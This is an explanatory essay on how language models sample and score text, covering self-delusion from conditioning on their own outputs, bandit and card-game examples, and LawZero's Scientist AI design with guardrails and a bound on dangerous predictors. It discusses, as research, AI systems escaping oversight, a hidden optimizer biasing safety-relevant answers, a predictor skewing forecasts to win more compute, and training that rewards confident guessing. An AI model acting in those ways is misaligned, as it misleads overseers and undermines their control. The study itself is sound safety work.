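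Karan and Du proved that low temperature doesn't reliably favor the most probable whole texts either. Suppose a story continues with a train journey with probability .4, and there is only one way to tell it. A flight has probability .6, split evenly among three versions. Greedy decoding picks the flight and produces a story with probability .2, although the train story has probability .4. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains that the temperature adjustment applies to each token separately and ignores how that token affects later ones. According to *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026), the mismatch is small when the candidate tokens differ little in what can follow them.

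Karan and Du also produced some of the better evidence for the second view. Their program writes a stretch of text, goes back to a random point and rewrites from there. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on the model's scores for the whole texts. On a set of mathematics problems, models using this method without further training nearly matched versions trained by reinforcement learning, and on a set of programming problems they did better. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* reports that, on realistic computing budgets, samplers of this kind don't accurately produce the intended preference for high-scoring texts, so the gains may have another cause. Either way, the procedure got better answers without changing the models' weights.

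### A sum too long to compute

The joint distribution contains the probability that the character reaches Rome, which is the sum of the scores of all stories in which the character arrives. That sum has too many terms to compute directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 possible texts of 200 tokens. The practical way to estimate it is to run the loop, and a thousand sampled stories usually give the probability to within about 3 percentage points.

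One can also ask the model directly whether the character will reach Rome and read off the probability of "Yes", but this scores a different text in a different forward pass. Next-token training doesn't force this probability to equal the share of the model's own stories that end in Rome, and in practice scored and written answers can disagree. The model may contain the answer in a form that only sampling can extract.

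### When the choice has to come first

A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters that looks random. Computing the hash is easy, but if the hash function is good, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) used this to argue that predicting text can be harder than producing it. A person who wants to write a hash followed by its source text picks the text first. A model predicting the same page from left to right gets the hash first, so it would have to work out the text from the hash to predict it.

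A commenter on the post considered what would happen if such a model wrote the page itself. In principle, the network could choose a phrase internally, write its hash and then write the phrase itself. The commenter argued that a network trained to predict will instead write a random hash followed by unrelated text. This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning is good.

Suppose each character of the hash is one of 16 symbols. The network can't determine which text the human author picked, so its best prediction gives every symbol a probability of 1/16. Training penalizes a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct symbol, which here is 4 bits. Suppose instead that the network selects a phrase in advance and gives a probability of .9 to the first character of that phrase's hash. The human author almost certainly picked a different phrase, so that character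 is correct only about one time in 16, and the average penalty rises to about 6.8 bits. Training therefore discourages selecting a phrase in advance, even though doing so would produce matching pairs when the model writes.

Sampling and scoring still agree in this case. The model gives almost all of its probability to mismatched pairs, so the loop writes them. The identity concerns the model's own distribution and doesn't imply that the output resembles human text. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes a chess commentary in which the model wrongly writes that the queen was captured and then continues as if it had been. The model can score that commentary too, as it can any other text.

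In the two-author story, nobody picks an author either, yet the results look as if somebody had. This works because the network can infer a suitable author from the choices so far. With a hash, the corresponding inference is infeasible. On paper, the probability of a pair can be split in two ways:

P(text) · P(hash | text) = P(hash) · P(text | hash)

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) notes that left-to-right order is only one way to factor a joint distribution. Other orders are mathematically equivalent, but one order may be easy for a network with limited computing power while another is practically impossible. A model can put off a choice if it can later find an option that fits the text so far, but not if the early text only makes sense coming from someone who had already chosen.

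Yudkowsky's other example is a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Fewer than 3 percent of four-digit numbers are products of two two-digit primes. If a model writes the product without first selecting the primes, usually no such primes will exist, however capable the model is. A network could memorize the suitable four-digit numbers, but not the suitable 600-digit ones.

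Commenters pointed out that the hash example works only if the source text is hard to guess. If only eight phrases were plausible, a network could learn their hashes and recognize the right one. A much stronger network might also break a particular hash function, though one could then choose a harder function. Most writing constrains what comes later far less than a hash does. A model can write the opening of a detective story without having chosen a murderer, because several suspects will usually fit the clues.

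Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models hold a choice they haven't revealed. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate conversations, they then asked about each number 200 times, with questions such as whether the number was 1. A model that had a number in mind and answered honestly would say yes to only one of the ten, so the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1. For eleven of the models, the total was below .05 because they almost always answered no.

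One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but it doesn't seem to have picked a number either. It answered yes to 7 in 60.5 percent of conversations, to 6 in 20 percent and to 8 in 12.5 percent. A number stored in the activations, like the teapot in twenty questions, would have been the same in every conversation. At temperature .1, the rate for 7 rose to 89.5 percent, and someone who saw only those answers could easily conclude that the model had picked 7.

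A hidden note containing the number or the source phrase would solve the problem, as it would in twenty questions. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues that language agents need a private working memory for such games, and *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) proposes a procedure in which the assistant commits to a number before it scores any guesses. Training could also help if it rewarded whole answers, because a matching pair would then receive a higher reward than a mismatched one.

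### A few lines of code

A practical argument also supports the second view. The loop is so simple that anyone with a scorer can turn the scorer into a writer, even without next-token probabilities. In the two-author story, "bold, bold" scores .34 and "bold" scores .50. Dividing .34 by .50 gives .68, the probability the loop needs for its second draw. Doing this for a full vocabulary takes one query per possible token, which is slow but not difficult. Leaving out the loop therefore gives little protection if outsiders can get scores for any text.

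But a part that is easy to add can still make a large difference. The same few lines of code let a transformer track five cups through a long series of swaps, which it probably can't do in one pass. The model could already score every correct record of the swaps, but someone who could only use it to score text would have to work out the record themselves or search an enormous number of candidates. Similarly, with the same weights, a model that can compute hashes will produce a phrase and hash that match if it first writes the phrase in a hidden note, but a mismatched pair if it has to start with the hash.

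## The view that a model's own output is an action and not evidence

When a model writes a whole story by itself, it can't be wrong about what happens next, because it writes that too. In most uses, though, part of the text comes from somewhere else, such as a user's reply or a program's error message. According to the third view, a model that reads its own words in such an exchange the way it reads everyone else's will draw false conclusions.

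In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the mistake in terms of cause and effect. Conditioning on an event treats it as evidence about its causes, while intervening treats it as set independently of those causes, so that it gives no information about them. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing its needle down by hand is not. They argue that a model should condition on text from outside and intervene on text it sampled itself. A model that conditions on both takes its own output as evidence about facts it never observed, which they call self-delusion.

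### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right box. A model trains on many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The prize's location is θ, and the opened box is a.

As a spectator, the model does well. It gives each box a probability of ½, and once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule locates the prize:

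P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = 1 · ½ / ½ = 1

The model now predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right because this expert never errs.

Suppose instead that the model has to choose, and it samples box 1 from the same even odds. If it conditions on that draw, the calculation above applies unchanged, and the prize again seems certain. It would have seemed just as certain if the model had drawn box 2. In fact, the model will find a frog half the time.

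The error comes from the factor P(a | θ). It describes how the expert's choice depended on the prize's location, but the model's draw didn't depend on it at all. Intervening, written do(a), drops this factor, so the posterior stays where it started:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½

The model can still learn from what happens next. If it opens box 1 and sees a frog, the prize must be in box 2. Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command, so that it doesn't mistake the body's own movements for outside events. On one hypothesis, this is why people can't tickle themselves.

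None of this contradicts the identity between sampling and scoring. In the records, "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize" each have probability ½, and a model that writes both parts will correctly produce one of these lines. The problem arises when a real box supplies the second part instead of the model.

### Five arms and an unlucky pull

Real experts make mistakes, and real outcomes involve luck, so Ortega and colleagues also work through a bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. One of five arms, picked at random, is the best. It gives a reward with probability .75, and each of the others does so with probability .25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability .6, and each other arm with probability .1. A model takes the expert's place, given all these figures but not which arm is best.

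Say that it draws arm 3 first and gets nothing. Conditioning gives each arm a weight equal to its prior probability, times the chance that the expert would have pulled arm 3 if that arm were the best, times the chance of no payment:

- Arm 3: 1/5 × .6 × .25 = .03
- Each other arm: 1/5 × .1 × .75 = .015

The five weights add up to .09, so arm 3 has a probability of .03/.09 = 1/3. Intervening leaves out the expert's .6 and .1:

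- Arm 3: 1/5 × .25 = .05
- Each other arm: 1/5 × .75 = .15

These add up to .65, which gives arm 3 a probability of .05/.65 = 1/13. The model then picks its next arm by averaging the expert's habits over these probabilities:

| | Before the pull | Conditioning | Intervening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm 3 is the best | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| Each other arm is the best | 1/5 | 1/6 | 3/13 |
| Next pull is arm 3 | .20 | .27 | .14 |
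| Next pull is any given other arm | .20 | .18 | .22 |

Arm 3 lost, but conditioning on the pulls makes it the favorite, because each pull multiplies its odds against any other arm by 6, while a missing payment only divides them by 3. After ten unpaid pulls in a row, conditioning would put the probability that arm 3 is the best at 99.6 percent. This reasoning is sound for a spectator watching someone who knows the best arm, since a person who knows it and keeps pulling arm 3 is probably having bad luck. But if the model picked arm 3 at random, no run of losses on that arm will ever correct the mistake.

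The paper shows three sampled games of twenty pulls for each method, in which arm 1 is the best. Under conditioning, one game settled on arm 1. Another pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm paid only five times, and never tried arm 1. The third pulled arm 2 fourteen times and arm 1 once. Under intervening, all three games tried several arms and then pulled arm 1 in at least four of the last five rounds. Intervening here is equivalent to Thompson sampling, in which the player draws a guess about the best arm from the current posterior and acts as an expert would if the guess were true.

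Six games are only an illustration, but *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a similar five-armed game, run for 2,000 steps and averaged over 100 trials. At some settings, the player that conditioned on its own pulls picked a random arm and repeated it to the end, so it was right a fifth of the time. The player that intervened matched the expert at every setting where the feedback gave any information. Poor training can't explain the difference, because both players followed exact formulas that differed in a single factor.

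A slight change in the settings could make the conditioning player fail instead of succeed, and the arithmetic suggests why. If the best arm paid 95 percent of the time and the others 5 percent, a missing payment would divide the odds by 19, which more than cancels the factor of 6. Swamy and colleagues also found that the conditioning player did better when the expert made more mistakes, which brings the factor of 6 closer to 1.

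### From slot machines to conversations

In a conversation, the hidden variable θ might be the user's intention, or a fact that the user knows and the text doesn't show. Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which the user supplies the first and third words and the model supplies the second. Conditioning on all three gives:

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

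Intervening on the model's word removes only the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁). The model's word still appears in the last factor, because the user's reply may depend on it. If a chatbot asks "Is it raining?" and the user answers "yes", the question isn't evidence of rain, but we need it to interpret the answer.

The paper opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that lists cheeseburgers on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers the next time the customer asks. Ortega and colleagues attribute the reversal to the chatbot's own sentences, which entered its context as ordinary evidence. The example fits the theory only loosely, because by then the chatbot had also written that tacos were on the menu. Its own sentences therefore supported both answers, while the customer's supported tacos.

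*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example. A model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named a paper's author mostly knew who the author was. If the model treats its own guess like their statements, it will go on writing as if Maxwell were the author.

How much this matters depends on what else is in the text. If the user has pasted in the paper's title page, the author is no longer hidden, and conditioning and intervening give the same result. Ortega and colleagues expect the largest difference when the outside text is ambiguous and the model can't gather more. They also warn about generated text ending up in training data. A later model would learn the guess about Maxwell as if a well-informed person had written it.

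Pretraining gives a network no reason to distinguish its own output from other text, since people wrote all the text it learned to predict. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. The model picks a box, and then an expert reveals which box they would have picked at the same point. Training penalizes the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, and the game continues from the model's own choice. The model's past choices are unrelated to the hidden fact, so the network learns not to infer anything from them.

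This requires an expert who is present during training. Recordings aren't enough, because once the model picks a different box than the expert did, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

### When a model's own words are good evidence

Intervening can change beliefs about the hidden variable. If a host waits for the player to choose a box and then puts the prize in it, the choice causes the prize's location. A player who opens box 1 can then be certain the prize is there, and intervening gives the same answer as conditioning. Ortega and colleagues make this point in a general remark about cause and effect. They don't apply it to characters or plans, but it seems to extend to them.

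Twenty questions is a good test case because a chatbot can play either side. When the chatbot answers the questions, nobody has chosen an object. If it writes that the object is breakable, that rules out cannonballs, and the answer can't be wrong because there is no other fact for it to contradict. When the user has chosen the object and the chatbot guesses "teapot", the user's reply is evidence about the object, but the guess is not.

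The same distinction applies to the story with a bold or a cautious author. If the story is new, its author exists only in the text, and a bold first choice helps to make the author bold. The model is then right to raise the posterior for a bold author from .50 to .80, and doing so amounts to committing to one. Suppose instead that the model is filling gaps in a damaged manuscript by one of two real writers, one bold and one cautious. Its own bold sentence is not evidence about which of them wrote the manuscript, so the probability should stay at .50.

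Intervening on every token would damage a new story. The posterior would stay at .50 whatever the loop sampled, so the three choices would agree no more often than in three separate queries. A plan would be damaged less, because intervening only blocks the inference from a sentence back to its hidden causes. The sentence would still affect later text, so a character who has announced a train journey would usually take the train.

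A persona's consistency and its delusions can therefore come from the same mechanism, and a single sentence can involve both. For example, an assistant might write, "I'm a careful engineer, and I've checked that the bridge can carry the truck." Writing this can make the persona careful, at least in tone, but it doesn't affect whether the bridge is strong enough. A model that treats both claims the same way will keep writing as confidently as someone who had checked.

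Calculations are less clear-cut. Ortega and colleagues' formulas describe an ideal predictor that has already drawn every conclusion its information allows, so its own output gives it no new information. But if a real network adds a long column of numbers over many written steps and gets 482, a later pass that couldn't repeat the sum can reasonably rely on that figure. The figure is as reliable as the steps that produced it, which isn't true of a guess about Maxwell.

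### A player that expects to blunder

Douglas and colleagues restate self-delusion using the example of an expert stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise, trades accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model trains on the trades and their results but never sees the expert's information. In its data, both buying and selling lead to profit. When the model trades in the expert's place, it picks at random and loses half the time, but it predicts a profit from every trade.

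They also describe a related failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, where the hidden variable is the skill of the player whose moves the model is predicting. Their example is a card game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any game that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes later. All other games lose.

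Players who pick at random win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart, so a third of the winning games start with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. A model trained on these players and asked to produce a winning game follows those proportions, so it usually opens with a heart. Yet it would win every time if it opened with a diamond, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with two more diamonds. The model's opening suits a player who is likely to blunder later, which the model would not do. Douglas and colleagues conclude that simulated agents will sometimes avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row.

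### Retraining on the model's own games

Both failures arise because the model learned from other players. Douglas and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, repeatedly retraining the model on its own games removes both failures.

In the card game, retraining consists of letting the model play, keeping the games it wins and training it on those. Its diamond openings now win every time and its heart openings half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. The probability of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. The general proof covers games with a finite number of positions, moves and rounds and a reward at the end. It assumes that the original model gives every move a nonzero probability and that the retraining is perfect.

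In principle, one round of trading and retraining is enough to correct self-delusion. When the model trades at random in the real market, half its purchases lose money. A model retrained on those records predicts a profit half the time, which is correct. The results have to come from the market. If the model wrote them itself, the new records would show a profit on every trade, and retraining would preserve the delusion.

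Douglas and colleagues tried this with small Decision Transformers, which are trained on recorded games and can take a desired result as input and predict the moves of players who achieved it. In one game, the player had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings never changed, while the other five varied from game to game, and only the experts in the training data knew them. The researchers measured delusion as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probability that the lock was open and the true probability. This divergence is zero when the two match. Retraining the model on its own games, with failures marked as failures, reduced the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate at opening the lock only rose from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

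Another model trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. The researchers then asked it for winning games, let it play 10,000 games against a random opponent, retrained it on those games and repeated the procedure. They measured incoherence by how much the model's moves changed when they asked it to win:

| | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
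| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | .71 | .62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | .82 | .68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | .83 | .68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The scores improved, but incoherence fell and then rose again. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears eventually. But it shows that better play doesn't prove that the underlying failure is going away.

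### Reinforcement learning on sampled answers

Many current language models go through something like this retraining, because reinforcement learning uses answers sampled from the model, which contain its own guesses. Douglas and colleagues suggest that such training may improve models partly by weakening delusions and reducing incoherence. Instruction tuning on answers written by people is different, because the model again learns to imitate writers who had information it lacks.

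How well the remedy works should depend on how developers score the answers. If a program checks a final answer against the correct one, a model that guesses early and builds on the guess will often fail, so training favors checking the guess first. If the scorer can't tell whether Maxwell wrote the paper, standing by the guess can score as well as withdrawing it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common training and testing methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing can only raise the score. Training on this score would teach the model to write "Maxwell" but not to doubt the name afterward.

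Reinforcement learning also differs from the retraining in the proof, where Douglas and colleagues train the model to predict what followed its moves. That retraining corrects the model's expectations directly, whereas reinforcement learning mainly changes what the model writes. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained on human preferences in this way predict text worse than the models they started from, even when the text is instructions and chats. This makes it harder to read their token probabilities as the beliefs of a predictor that has learned from its mistakes.

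Experiments on language models give the theory partial support. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a bandit problem with ten buttons. They made up a history of presses, picking buttons at random and repeating the last one up to 100 times, and presented it as what the model had tried. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, even when its reward was low. This resembles the conditioning player stuck on arm 3, although simply copying frequent words would produce the same result.

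The model with 27 billion parameters chose the most frequent button only 14 percent of the time. It tended instead to settle on the most rewarding button it had tried and leave others untested. Even after writing out a correct calculation of which button to try next, it chose the best button tried so far, rather than the recommended one, in more than half of cases.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models on their own written reasoning with reinforcement learning, using the rewards from the buttons. The share of presses on the most frequent button fell from 70 to 35 percent when the history contained at most ten repetitions, but stayed high when it contained many. This training weakened the error without removing it, though the same change would occur if it had only broken a habit of copying.

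To treat its own words as actions, a model must also be able to distinguish them from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that post-trained models respond differently to text they generated. In the model studied across its training stages, this difference appeared before reinforcement learning began. But a model may recognize a sentence as its own and still give it no less weight as evidence.

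Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, came closest to testing that directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded the probability it gave its answer. Then they asked again, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some versions they added advice from an invented second model. The first answer gave the model no new information about the city, so seeing it shouldn't have raised the model's confidence.

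Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence. Without advice, its confidence was on average almost exactly what an ideal observer would have had when the answer was hidden, but .21 too high when the answer was visible. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when the answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also held on to answers they could see.

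Simple copying doesn't account for the result. In a separate task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed these substituted answers in 74.5 percent of cases, but changed its own answers in only 8.8 percent.

The effect also depended on the answer's stated source. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it about as often (33.2 percent) as when the answer was hidden (31.3 percent). This is nearly the reverse of what Ortega and colleagues recommend. On their account, a model should give no weight to its own answer but could give some to another model's, unless the two know exactly the same things.

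Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. They compare it to theories in which people infer from their own earlier choice what evidence they had for it, which would be close to self-delusion. However, they measured confidence as the probability of giving an option as the final answer. People tend to repeat an answer they have already stated, so a persona that did the same would produce the same probabilities as a model that had become more confident about the city's latitude.

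## The view that scoring statements avoids agency

If a model goes wrong by treating its own sentences as evidence, one remedy is to keep it from reading them. People would ask the model for the probability of a statement, use the answer, and leave that answer out of the model's next input. The most developed plan of this kind is LawZero's Scientist AI. LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

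The plan is inspired by physics. A good simulator of physical laws predicts where an apple will land without preferring one spot to another. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that an AI system could also predict the world, including people and their goals, without having goals itself.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds definitions and proofs. It states requirements for the data and the training and works out what follows from them, but reports no experiments.

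### A probability for a statement about the world

The central component is the Predictor. It takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given that x is true. The statement must be either true or false, like "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" or "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'". "Hello!" on its own doesn't qualify.

Training pushes the Predictor toward a Bayesian posterior:

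Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is a fixed set of n training records, and P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world. The prior favors short descriptions, halving a model's probability for each extra bit. Once the prior and the data are fixed, each query has one correct answer and an ideal Predictor has nothing to choose, except when the context has probability zero, such as a contradiction. Any answer would then be consistent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed rejecting such queries because that freedom could let a hidden goal influence the answer.

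The Predictor's probability that a statement is true differs from a language model's probability of a string. A language model has to divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", but the Predictor assigns one probability to the fact, however it is worded. When the chain rule is applied to a series of claims, the Predictor's probabilities multiply to give the probability that the whole argument is true, while a language model's give the probability that someone would write it.

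The Predictor is also stateless. Its answer depends only on the current query and the fixed weights, so identical queries get the same answer. Ordinary code around it controls whether the number is released.

### Who said it, and whether it is true

Training on raw text would undermine this, because people write for their own purposes. Text sampled from such a model often looks agentic, especially when the context sets a goal. Fornasiere and colleagues write in a footnote that this happens "through imitation, because humans are agents".

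LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which rewrites the training data before the Predictor is trained on it. Most sentences become records of who said what and when, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025: The Earth is constantly accelerating upward." That record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements appear as plain statements of fact. The truth of a quoted claim becomes a latent variable that the Predictor must estimate.

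Suppose that members of a flat-Earth forum would post "the Earth is flat" with probability .9 whether or not it was true. A thousand such posts leave the odds of a flat Earth unchanged, since .9/.9 = 1, so the Predictor learns only about the forum from them. Now suppose that a surveyor would report a flat Earth with probability .9 if it were flat and .1 if it weren't. That report would multiply the odds by 9. In a model trained on the raw text, however, a thousand copies of the forum's sentence make that sentence more probable.

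The 2026 paper doesn't provide a finished algorithm for this rewriting, and it has to assume that questions in factual form will work where the data contain almost only claims. To help with this, whenever a record says that someone claimed x, the training procedure must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor facts as explanations because a single fact can account for many people's statements. In his talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of these factual statements might drift during training, and he suggested tests for it.

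Contextualization doesn't remove the ability to write like a person. Bengio and colleagues point out that a good Predictor could still recover ordinary next-token probabilities if someone asked it, for each token, whether the author's text continued with that token. A few lines of code could then restart the sampling loop and bring back the persona, so the Predictor avoids writing as a persona only as long as nobody uses it this way.

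### Training without a stake in the outcome

The training process must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must not reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, and also less obvious feedback, such as keeping whichever version made the fewest errors after release. Bengio explains that a system trained to reduce its future errors could gain from biased answers that persuade engineers to give it more computing power. Training must exclude such feedback, whether actual or anticipated.

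The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If people later observe what an answer led to, they may record it as data for a future training run. The slow feedback loop through the world that Kulveit and colleagues described therefore remains possible, but no training run selects a Predictor for its effects on the next run.

Bengio and colleagues define this neutrality as a symmetry: if two possible futures are equally probable under the prior and follow from the same past, swapping them should not affect training. Their example is a point that moves one step left or right along a line, where the published forecast influences the direction. If the forecast gives "right" a probability between ¼ and ¾, the point moves right with that probability.

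Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a forecaster could steer the point without ever being wrong. To bring it to position 5, the forecaster would give "right" a probability of .75 when the point is to the left of 5 and .25 when it is to the right of it. The symmetry forbids this because it requires the forecast of "right" at each position to equal the forecast of "left" at the mirror-image position, such as 3 and −3. At position 0, both forecasts must therefore be .5, but steering toward 5 would require .75 for "right". The symmetry does allow steering toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

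The ideal posterior provably has this symmetry. A partly trained Predictor will have asymmetric errors, so the paper requires the symmetry only of the training process and its objective. The paper acknowledges that outsiders would find this requirement hard to test, and that exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences is still unresolved.

### Three properties that come apart

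The Scientist AI combines three properties. The Predictor doesn't read its own answers back, training doesn't reward consequences, and queries concern facts instead of utterances. Other systems have only some of these:

| System | Output returns as input | Training rewards consequences | What the probability is about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained language model scoring a string | No | No | An utterance |
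| The same model writing a story | Yes | No | Utterances |
| Chatbot trained on human ratings, asked once whether a claim is true | No | Yes | A fact, at least in form |
| Scientist AI's Predictor | No | No | A fact |
| Code that plans by querying the Predictor repeatedly | Yes, through the code | No | Facts |

Training on a fixed set of text, with no reward for consequences, doesn't prevent a model from adopting personas. Ordinary pretraining already works this way, and the resulting model writes in the voice of people with aims.

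Keeping a model from reading its own output isn't enough either. A chatbot that answers a single true-or-false question can't build up a persona in the text, but earlier training may have rewarded answers that pleased raters, which can bias its score toward those answers. A pretrained model's score for "I checked the bridge" still measures only how likely people are to write it.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

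Training might stop at a non-neutral Predictor even if the target is neutral. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this. The designers choose a harmful event H, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. Before the code releases an answer, a Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold α, the code withholds the answer.

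A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this Guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe. A limit of 0.1 would allow the odds of H to rise by up to about 10 percent. Since the Guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in its answers.

The theorem groups Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. At every step of training:

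P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are initialized at random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share is at most C · R in every band, so it is at most C · R overall. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

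Most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions:

- **Training must not favor the dangerous Predictors much.** The theorem assumes that some finite C exists, but the bound is only useful if C is small enough. Consequence invariance makes a small C plausible without proving it.
- **Dangerous Predictors must be rare in every band from the start.** This is an argument about R, which nobody has established for a specific harm.
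- **Random initialization must give some probability to anything training can produce.** Otherwise the starting shares say nothing about the result.
- **The ideal posterior must itself be safe behind the Guardrail.** Many answers could each stay below α and together exceed A_safe. The inequality doesn't need this assumption, but the wider safety case does.
- **Nobody may have chosen the prior or the data to steer the outcome.**

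The theorem also measures harm by the ideal posterior's probabilities. If the training data don't reveal a hazard, the Guardrail won't detect it and the definition of "dangerous" won't cover it.

Bengio and colleagues say that C and R can't be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band could refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it. Drawing networks at random would be of little use, since almost none would predict as well as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

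### Why the harm has to take many wrong answers

If a single wrong answer could cause the harm, and one Predictor in a hundred gave that answer, R would be about .01, which is far too high for a catastrophe. The argument therefore covers only harms that require very large errors or many wrong answers that fit together. It doesn't cover honest isolated mistakes or deliberate misuse.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is .01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative.

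An appendix offers a geometric version. Treat each query as one dimension and the Predictor's errors as an arrow in that space. The Predictor is dangerous only if enough of the arrow's squared length falls in the dimensions that matter for the harm. If m of d dimensions matter and the arrow's direction is random, the average share is m/d, and the probability of a share of at least v, where v exceeds m/d, is at most

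exp[−(d/2) · (v ln(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m/d)))]

If 100 of 10,000 queries matter, they account for 1 percent of the squared error on average. The probability that they account for 5 percent or more is below 10⁻⁸⁹.

### What could coordinate the errors

The Predictor answers each query without access to its other answers, so the wrong answers can't be coordinated in the way that a persona's choices are. A persona's later choices can be based on text it has already produced, such as "I'll take the train."

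But a network's answers all come from the same weights. A thermometer that reads two degrees low makes the same error every day, though it stores nothing from the day before. Likewise, a network could contain one rule that makes it underestimate harm whenever a conversation is friendly, and that rule could produce all 10,000 wrong approvals. If one network in a thousand had such a rule, the share of dangerous networks would be .001 instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

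Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the geometric estimate can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which many networks of similar loss differ. They also include a correction in case random initialization favors some patterns over others, but they don't estimate its size. Their main reply is that a consistent pattern of underestimated harm raises the training loss, since training must include plenty of safety-related queries. This reply works well against a broad rule about friendly conversations, but less well against a rule that applies only in situations that training rarely covers, because such a rule adds little to the loss.

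They also consider a deliberate version, in which an optimizer hidden in the weights gives coherent explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety. They argue that the optimizer would either show up in the explanations or produce the same pattern of errors, but concede that knowledge the network can't put into words might not show up in the explanations.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues rely more on the lack of memory. They argue that having a goal means making an arbitrary choice of what to value, and that an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice. They therefore want a "fresh instance" for every query, with any internal recurrence reset.

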